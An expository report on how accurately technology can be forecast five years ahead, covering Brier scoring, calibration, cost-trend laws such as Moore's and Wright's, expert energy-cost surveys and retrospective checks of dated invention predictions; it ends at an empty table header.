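# How well technology can be predicted five years ahead, and whether more intelligent forecasters do it better

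## What a five-year technology forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques will be able to do, when they will arrive and how widely people will use them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the organised discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. A committee under Theodore von Kármán surveyed such technologies for the Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, which began advising the Air Force soon afterwards, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then change their own. Private companies took up forecasting in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s.

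It has proved hard to settle how much of the next five years of technology anyone can foresee, and whether more intelligent people or more capable machines foresee more of it than others do. Both questions require a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones, which is itself disputed. Accuracy is the thing to measure when comparing forecasters. The National Research Council argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, even if it is inaccurate. That test is sensible for a government department, but it mixes the forecaster's performance with the decision-maker's. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, separates quality from value in its guide to checking weather forecasts. For example, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but has almost no use.

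### Levels, milestones and adoption

Someone who expects to buy an electric car in five years might want to know how far a mid-priced car will then go on one charge, which is the level of a measured quantity. They might ask whether any maker will by then sell a car that recharges in five minutes, which is a milestone. They might also ask about adoption, such as what share of the cars in their town will be electric, because that will affect how many chargers there are.

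A forecast of an electric car's range usually extends a past trend, and it can be wrong by a little or a lot. A forecast of 450 kilometres is still useful if the actual figure turns out to be 500. Serious errors occur when the forces behind the trend change, a risk that the National Research Council says applies to all extrapolation. For instance, carmakers might decide that buyers prefer a cheaper car with a smaller battery, and range would stop rising even though battery chemistry kept improving.

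Whether a car can charge in five minutes is a yes-or-no question. If the best car on sale needs six minutes, the answer is no, and a single obstacle such as a safety rule can delay a five-minute car past the deadline. Forecasters often have no series of past values to extend for questions like this, so they have to judge how many obstacles remain.

Adoption can fall short of expectations even when a technology works as its makers promised, because it also depends on landlords, taxes and the price of petrol. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills. A product following the simplest such curve, the logistic, might take ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its market. A forecaster who gets the shape exactly right but puts the midpoint two years too early will predict a share of 50% in a year when the true share is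 29%. In the early, flat part of the curve, the same two-year error makes the forecast only about six percentage points too high.

Real forecasting exercises mix the three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers questions from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the tonnes of carbon dioxide that direct-air-capture plants would remove.

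Any forecast needs wording that strangers could check later. One tournament question asked about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 influenza in China, which the organisers defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Older technology forecasts were seldom this precise. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found that many were too vague to judge, and that the facts needed to check some of the precise ones were hard to find.

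### The Brier score

For forecasts stated as probabilities, the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in weather forecasting in 1950. Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. It runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2, for complete confidence in something that did not happen.

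Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, illustrate it with a forecast of 75% on a question with two outcomes. Say the forecaster gives 75% to the five-minute car arriving by the deadline, and so 25% to its not arriving. If it arrives:

(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If it does not:

(0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125

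The penalty for the miss is nine times the penalty for the hit. A forecaster who answers 50% scores 0.5 either way. Someone who is right to be 75% sure will still score 1.125 one time in four, so a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and an average over many questions is needed to measure it.

Squaring the gaps encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 75% and says so has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. Saying 100% or 50% instead worsens the expected score to 0.5. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, like this one, it gives the honest report a better expected score than any other. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if the gaps were added up without squaring, the best strategy would always be to say 0% or 100%.

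Two other conventions are widely used and easily cause confusion. Weather forecasters and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of AI forecasters, score only the probability of the event itself, not its complement. This exactly halves the score on yes-or-no questions, so answering 50% gives 0.25. Scores here are on the 0-to-2 scale unless marked otherwise. The second convention is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues proposed because few people can interpret a score such as 0.086, which is in squared units of probability. They take the square root of the halved score, subtract it from 1 and express the result as a percentage. Perfect foresight gives 100%, always answering 50% gives 50%, and putting 75% on everything that happened and 25% on everything that did not gives 75%. They also say that the index remains strictly proper. This is wrong for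 a single question, because the index then depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, but the difference hardly matters over a large set of questions.

A forecast of a level need not involve probabilities, and then the natural measure of its accuracy is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For quantities that grow or shrink many times over, such as computing speed, the ratio of the two is more informative than the difference. One can also turn a level into a yes-or-no question by setting a threshold ("above 500 kilometres by the end of the period") and use the Brier score. This is somewhat arbitrary, because a forecaster who was far off can score better than one who was only slightly off but on the wrong side of the threshold.

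### Calibration, discrimination and simple baselines

Statisticians routinely break an average Brier score into several components. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives a worked example with 64 forecasts, each at one of five probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
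| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Calibration is how closely the probabilities in the first column match the frequencies in the last. This forecaster was well calibrated in the middle of the range but poorly at the ends. A quarter of the events the forecaster was "certain" would not happen did happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In the same table, the forecaster gave an average probability of 63% to events that happened and 35% to those that did not. The two abilities are separate. Someone who knew only that 30 of the 64 events would occur, and answered 47% every time, would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

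On the 0-to-2 scale, the forecaster's score of 0.398 breaks down as 0.498 + 0.023 − 0.123. The 0.498 is the difficulty of the questions, which the forecaster cannot change. It is highest when about half the events happen and falls towards zero when nearly all or nearly none happen. The 0.023 is the penalty for imperfect calibration. The 0.123 is credit for sorting the events into more and less likely groups, which is called resolution and is closely related to discrimination. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) describes this breakdown as a standard method for checking forecasts.

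A low score may prove little because of the difficulty term. Suppose one of 50 proposed breakthroughs will come about within five years. Someone who knows nothing about any of them and gives each a 2% chance will average 0.039. Many participants in the political tournament that Mellers and colleagues analysed knew a good deal about their questions, but the average participant scored 0.30 because those questions were harder.

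In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army began issuing tornado forecasts and claimed that more than 95% were correct. A critic replied that saying "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's figures, reproduced by CAWCR, show that he warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred and raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the cases without one. His forecasts therefore had some ability to distinguish tornado cases from the rest, which always saying "no tornado" could not do, even though it would have been correct more often.

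The remedy is to compare every forecaster with a baseline, a simple mechanical forecast that anyone could make. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes, or 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. The forecaster in the table removes 20% of the error of someone who always answers 47%. A claim that a group "forecasts well" means little unless the baseline is known, because some baselines are easier to beat than others. Mellers and colleagues used equal probabilities for all outcomes, an easy baseline that would have scored 0.53, and their average participant removed about 43% of its error. For technology, the usual baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues", and both can be hard to beat where quantities move slowly or steadily.

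Scores can also mislead when people choose which questions to answer. Participants in the tournament attempted 121 of the 199 questions on average, and a cautious person could have looked good by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore measured each forecast against everyone else's on the same question. This makes comparisons between people fair, but the scores show only how well people did relative to each other, not how predictable the world was.

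### What intelligence tests measure

In this report, cognitive ability means what intelligence tests measure. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor that each test measures imperfectly. Forecasting researchers have mostly used three short tests.

Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices show a grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes the pattern. This requires no vocabulary or schooling, only the ability to find a rule from examples. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer to measure whether someone stops to check. In one item from an extended version, test-takers are told, roughly, that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and they decide whether it follows that roses are flowers. It does not follow, but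 most people want to say yes because they know that roses are flowers. Numeracy tests cover working with percentages and probabilities. A numerate person asked whether oil will pass $115 a barrel by a certain date looks at how far the current price is from $115 and how often it has moved that far in the time available.

These tests are imprecise. Between 86% and 93% of participants correctly answered each of the three numeracy questions that Mellers and colleagues used, so the questions barely distinguished between them. Scores on Raven's matrices and the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated at 0.38, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means the two tests rank people identically.

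Knowledge is distinct from ability. The same study measured it with true-or-false quizzes about current affairs, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had settled their border dispute. Knowing how the United Nations can delay a vote helps with a question about recognising a Palestinian state, and skill at finding patterns can't replace that knowledge. The quiz scores correlated with Raven's scores at only 0.05 and 0.08, though everyone in the sample had a university degree and the correlation might well be stronger in a broader population. Forecasting skill is distinct from both, and the only test of it is whether a person's forecasts keep being more accurate than other people's on new questions. Calling good forecasters intelligent because they forecast well would be circular, since whether intelligence improves forecasting still has to be tested.

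### Who makes the forecasts, and how far ahead

Studies of accuracy often compare domain experts, superforecasters and the educated public. Domain experts have professional knowledge of the field, as a battery chemist does when forecasting battery prices. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments rather than their knowledge of the field, chiefly by the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers selected the top 2% of participants after the first year. Members of the educated public have little or no forecasting experience, and their well-informed guesses serve as a baseline.

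An aggregate forecast is the mean or median of many people's answers, treated as if one forecaster had given it. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so an aggregate is usually more accurate than most of its members. Comparing one group's median with another group's individual forecasts is therefore unfair to the individuals. Machine forecasters are either single language models or larger systems built around them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, from the company Cassi AI, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models, so its forecast is also a kind of aggregate.

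Researchers have mostly tested the link between intelligence and accuracy on political and economic questions with a short horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. In the study by Mellers and colleagues, questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. Technology forecasts run for years, and the people who collected them rarely tested the forecasters' intelligence. In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked professionals for forecasts up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, but the forecasts were about politics. Karger and colleagues are now collecting forecasts at eight horizons from a week to ten years, and the five-year forecasts from their first round, in 2024, resolve in 2029. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Until then,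 any claim that more intelligent people forecast technology better over five years rests on extrapolating from months to years and from politics to engineering.

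## How predictable measured trends in cost and performance are

Anyone can forecast the cost of an established product by extending its past trend, and this works fairly well over five years. Researchers have tested the method on dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer, and can estimate in advance how large the error is likely to be. Their evidence covers five-year technology forecasts but doesn't include the forecasters' intelligence scores.

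### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore showed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a microchip was growing exponentially. Carver Mead coined the name "Moore's law", according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year. For example, a $100 battery that gets 10% cheaper each year costs $90 after one year and $59 after five.

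Wright's law is older and predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell as a power of the number already built, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts. Cost therefore falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the percentage is 20%, a battery that costs $100 now will cost $80 once manufacturers have doubled the total number made, whether that takes two years or ten.

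The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters for policy. If Wright's law describes what causes progress, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls at the same pace however much the government buys. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the laws by hindcasting on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production. They fitted each law to the data available up to a past year, then checked its forecasts against the costs that followed.

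Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the technologies differed from each other about ten times as much as the rules did. A more elaborate rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The test also somewhat favored Wright's law, which predicts cost from production, because it used actual production figures that a real forecaster would have had to guess.

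The two rules perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls in proportion to e^(−at) and cumulative production grows in proportion to e^(gt), where t is time, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years, a fall of 26% per doubling is the same as a fall of about 10% a year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago, and Nagy and colleagues found that the relationship held closely across their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one rule is wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging the two would achieve little.

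Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates it to cumulative production, give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially, as it eventually must. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law with a plausible slowdown in deployment. They consider it an open question which law is better.

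### How the error grows with the horizon

Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. Solar prices had risen shortly before 2009. The forecast began with a sudden drop because it followed the average trend line rather than starting from the latest price.

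Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast from the latest price. They use a random walk with drift, in which the natural logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A drift of −0.10 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.10), or 0.905, each year. In this model, the effect of a shock lasts. For example, Quartz reported that solar prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon had become expensive. Someone who fitted a straight line to past prices would expect prices to return to the line, while someone using the random walk would apply the usual rate of decline to the new price.

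The forecast is simply the latest log cost plus the average past yearly change times the number of years ahead. Its expected squared error is:

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the yearly volatility, or typical size of a shock, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, and τ is the horizon in years. The τ term in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more at longer horizons and less with more data. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for K also being an estimate, and is close to 1 unless the history is short.

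Take a product with a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.10 and 20 years of data. Titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, has almost exactly these values. After five years the median cost is e^(−0.5), or 61% of today's. The expected squared error is:

0.10² × 19/17 × (5 + 25/20) = 0.070

The square root is 0.264, so the range within one standard deviation either side of the median runs from e^(−0.764) to e^(−0.236), or from 47% to 79% of today's cost. After ten years the median is 37% and the range is 24% to 55%. The top of the range is 1.7 times the bottom at five years and 2.3 times at ten. A short history widens the range more than forecasting a few years further ahead does. With only five yearly changes in the data, the five-year range would be 39% to 95%.

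Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only the five most recent yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. They attribute this to autocorrelated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast cost decline tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this and set it to 0.63 for all technologies, the value that best matched the errors.

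The correction deserves some suspicion because it was tuned on the same errors it was meant to explain. Estimating autocorrelation directly from the price histories gave only about 0.25, too low to account for the errors. Direct estimates from such short histories are unreliable, but part of the excess error could also have some other cause. On the other hand, a single number brought the formula into line with the data at nearly all 20 horizons, which the tuning did not guarantee. With the correction, the five-year range in the example widens to 43–86%, and the chance that the product will cost more in five years than now rises from about 3% to about 7%.

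Applying the corrected formula to some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility illustrates how much technologies differ. Costs are percentages of the last recorded cost.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Median after five years | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 90% | 85% to 96% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 82% | 69% to 97% |
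| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 61% | 37% to 99% |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 8% | 4% to 18% |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 1.5% | 0.06% to 36% |

Technologies that improve faster are generally harder to forecast. The five-year forecast for DNA sequencing is nearly useless for budgeting, although it leaves little doubt that sequencing will become much cheaper. Extrapolation also improves most on a "no change" forecast when the trend is fast. If the model is right, extending the trend removes about two-thirds of the squared error of a "no change" forecast for the product in the worked example, but about 5% for primary aluminium, which has a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.08.

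One of the paper's forecasts can now be checked. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and a drift of −0.10 implies a median forecast of $0.30 for 2023, or about $0.34 in 2020 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, about a fifth lower and well within one standard deviation. They also report that the method's forecasts for renewables have typically stayed within their 95% ranges. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the ten-year 95% range for solar modules runs from less than a quarter of the median to more than four times the median. Farmer also helped develop the method.

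### Energy experts compared with extrapolation

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether experts predicted the costs of six energy technologies better than formulas fitted to past data. It used past expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of future costs as well as a best guess. It compared these with forecasts made from similar starting dates using versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

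The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were generally closer to it. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the medians were closer for five of six technologies, over horizons of at most ten years. The experts' ranges were also too narrow, which is a common problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident.

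However, nearly all the forecasts, including the models', were too pessimistic about nearly all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are far from independent and are weaker evidence for the models than six separate wins would be. Forecasters can't correct for this pessimism by always assuming faster progress, because in Farmer and Lafond's broader set of technologies, progress at long horizons was if anything slightly slower than forecast. Experts have also been too optimistic, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three for several decades.

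Experts underestimated how far the cost of wind power would fall over five years. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 leading wind specialists in 2015 for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. Each gave a median forecast, a low forecast that costs had only a 10% chance of falling below, and a high forecast that costs had only a 10% chance of exceeding. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared these forecasts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019 the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the data source, and from offshore wind by 28% to 49%. Both fell further than even the typical expert's low forecast.

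The survey had asked respondents to ignore interest rates and steel prices, which both turned out favourably, but this explains only about five percentage points of the error in the onshore forecast. Turbines also grew faster than expected. By 2019 their capacity had grown by nearly half the amount the experts expected by 2030. Auctions, in which developers compete to offer the lowest price, probably pushed costs down as well. Social pressure may also have made the experts cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast.

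Wiser and colleagues argue that extrapolation would have done no better than the experts. Onshore wind costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% for each doubling of capacity, but in these five years they fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. The experts' median forecasts were consistent with the historical rate, so extrapolation would have given nearly the same forecast. Offshore wind costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, and extending that trend would have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, though they greatly underestimated how fast.

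This defends the experts' medians fairly well, but their ranges less well. Applied to the Danish turbine prices in the table, Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula gives a 10% low case of about 66% of the starting price after five years. The cost of electricity from onshore wind actually fell to between 64% and 72% of its starting level. Comparing turbine prices with electricity costs is rough, but it suggests that a forecaster who looked at how often other technologies had departed from their trends would have been less surprised.

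The more accurate forecasts for offshore wind tended to come from a smaller group whom the researchers had identified beforehand as leaders in the field. For onshore wind, they tended to come from experts who knew the whole system or several regions, rather than one component or one country. Accuracy did not depend on whether an expert worked for a company, a university or another kind of organisation. More accurate experts also left a wider gap between their median and low forecasts. This is some evidence that broad knowledge and an appreciation of uncertainty help, but none of these characteristics is a measure of cognitive ability. Costs also fell unusually fast during the period studied, which automatically favoured optimistic experts.

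In 2020 they surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs to fall by similar percentages to the 2015 group but from a much lower starting point. The new median forecast for onshore wind in 2050 was therefore 43% below the old one. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, note that most computer models of the energy system have also overestimated the cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that recent solar projections are still mostly higher than their own, but that updating the models' figures for current costs removes most of the gap. Checking current prices before debating the rate of decline should therefore improve five-year forecasts.

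### What a past trend leaves out

The technologies in these studies are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap, which excludes products that failed after a few years. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. They needed the complete records to make this selection, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which trends would continue. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a single book published in 1972.

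Farmer and Lafond removed half the technologies at random and got much the same results, so the findings don't depend on any handful of them. But this test gives no information about technologies that were never in the database. The error formula is best understood as applying to products that have been on sale for years and have been getting cheaper. It doesn't estimate how many promising technologies never reach that stage.

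A forecaster must also decide what to measure. These studies mostly use the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, but what counts as a unit can change over time. Televisions improved enormously, yet each still counted as one unit. Someone extrapolating the price of black-and-white sets could have been right about the price and still missed the switch to colour. A household considering solar power cares about the cost of electricity, which includes installation and borrowing as well as the solar module. Farmer and Lafond treat poorly chosen units as noise and expect that better ones would improve their forecasts. That seems right for testing a method, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose which quantity will matter in five years.

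Breaks in trend are harder to predict. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges allow for such reversals on average, because reversals occurred in the data they used to test the method, but the ranges can't be used to predict which technology's trend will reverse or when.

Forecasters can sometimes predict that a cost trend will change by splitting the cost into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while installation and the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. As the turbine becomes a smaller share of the total, the total must fall more slowly. They expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to go much below $35. For solar, the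 modules and the other costs have fallen together at about 12% a year, so Baumgärtner and Farmer see no such floor yet.

Long trends can also depend on a supply of new ideas. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the progress of computer chips as a series of overlapping S-curves, with a new technique taking over as each old one levels off. Extending the overall trend assumes that the next technique will arrive on time. The chip industry helped make that happen by using Moore's law to plan its research, but few other industries have had such a shared timetable.

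A very young technology may have no usable trend. Data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete have the same problem, since they cover only a few years. *The structure of technological learning*, which looks at the electrolysers used to make hydrogen, shows that reasonable models can give quite different forecasts from the same learning rate, depending, for instance, on whether they assume that experience in one country lowers costs in another.

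Experts may be more useful here if they assess a technology's design instead of forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. In a retrospective check on solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges overlap easily, so this is modest support, but it makes sense to ask engineers about machines they understand and use historical data to estimate how costs will fall.

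Even that can't be done until there is a design to rate. Farmer and Lafond's price history for solar begins in 1956, at $256 per watt. A forecaster in 1946 had no prices to use in predicting when a practical solar cell would appear.

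## The record of predicted inventions, and how accuracy falls with distance

When there are no past prices to extrapolate from, a forecaster has to predict an event, such as the first practical solar cell, and the year it will happen. Several researchers have collected old predictions of this kind and checked them against what happened. None of them tested the forecasters' intelligence, so their results are evidence about how predictable inventions are, but not about whether more intelligent forecasters predict them better.

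### Dated predictions, checked afterwards

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm, did the most systematic work for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists them: the method, the horizon, the field, the type of prediction, the technology's maturity, its complexity, the forecast's origin, the region it covered, and the kind of publication. Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference.

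The analysts treated each forecast as a dated event and searched for when, if ever, it happened. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the horizon. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that a car able to recharge in five minutes would go on sale in 2005. The forecast would have counted as successful if such a car had gone on sale between mid-2003 and mid-2006.

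*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded, both at one to five years and at six to ten years, but only 14% did at eleven years or more. So even within five years, about three in five predicted events came at the wrong time or not at all.

Forecasts succeeded at equal rates below and above five years, but the window for counting them as correct widens with the horizon. A three-year forecast could be wrong by about 11 months and an eight-year forecast by about 29. If the same share of forecasts fell inside both windows, the typical error in years must have grown roughly in proportion to the horizon. The standard was also harsh on short forecasts, since someone who named a year three years away had to get it almost exactly right.

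Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, but forecasts from consulting experts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is plausible, since a battery chemist knows which designs can work but has no special knowledge of when a factory will get its funding. However, nobody assigned methods to questions at random. Analysts extrapolate quantities that someone is already measuring, so quantitative methods may have been used on developments that were easier to date.

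According to New Space Economy, this first project checked 310 forecasts, and in 2012 the firm extended it to 1,055. Short-range forecasts and trend-based forecasts again did best. The analysts also tried to build a model to predict which forecasts would succeed, but failed.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, then paid for a similar study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked more than 400 of them, from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. Fewer than a third were about technology, and most of the rest concerned population, the economy or natural resources. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 37% beyond twenty, so accuracy did not fall with distance by this measure. The technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier study.

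The choice of reports probably explains much of the conflict. Among reports that supplied at least 25 forecasts, success ranged from 16% for a RAND study to 68% for a NASA report on space, a much bigger spread than the one between time horizons. Beyond ten years, a prediction's subject and who made it seem to matter more than its time horizon.

The same problem undermines the comparison between methods. Trend extrapolations succeeded 49% of the time and expert forecasts 17%, but all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, an early use of the Delphi method published in 1964. The National Research Council notes that RAND asked participants for breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which encourages people to list what they hope for. Half the extrapolations were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The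 difference in success rates is therefore weak evidence about experts in general.

Mullins estimates that random guesses at dates would have succeeded 21% of the time. The extrapolations clearly beat that rate, but the expert forecasts, at 17%, did not. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method beats guessing. She tested whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, and failing to find that a method is worse doesn't show that it is better. However, Open Philanthropy does not find this kind of comparison with random guessing convincing, even for the extrapolations.

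### Predictions for 2000 and for 2020

In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific backgrounds rate the predictions. According to Muehlhauser, each judge worked alone, using a five-point scale where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant the prediction was wrong to different degrees. A prediction passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

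About 45% of the predictions passed. In computing and communications about 80% did, and in every other field fewer than half did. The four best-rated predictions were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation. The other two were the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

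Computers, lasers and communications satellites all existed in 1967, so the successful predictions were mostly about how far a working technology would spread and improve. By contrast, nobody had ever put a person into hibernation. Albright offers a similar explanation for the predictions about computing. Computing was already getting cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could ask what people would do with much cheaper computers. On this account, the predictions succeeded because they rested on a steady trend, as successful cost forecasts do.

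Kahn and Wiener seem to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their main list. That statement is ambiguous, but they also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser notes that those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the innovations on the main list above 83%. If they had given each of the 100 innovations on that list a probability of 92.5% and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.95, worse than the 0.50 they would get by answering 50% every time.

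Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about technologies that gather, process or disrupt information averaged 0.87, and those about technologies with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Statements about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50.

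Predictions about computing and information technology were more accurate than those about other fields in all three sets of forecasts, including the one that Fye and colleagues examined. This pattern is probably real, but it comes from a single long period in which computing improved unusually fast and steadily. It supports the rule that predictions are more reliable when they rest on a strong existing trend.

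Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 at 20 to 30 years is far higher than the 14% that Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years, but most of the difference could come from how each study defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, so an invention that came far too early counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that had appeared by the deadline, however early, and one tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough. They also excluded vague statements before scoring. They published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so a few of the failures may have come true in time.

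| Source | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
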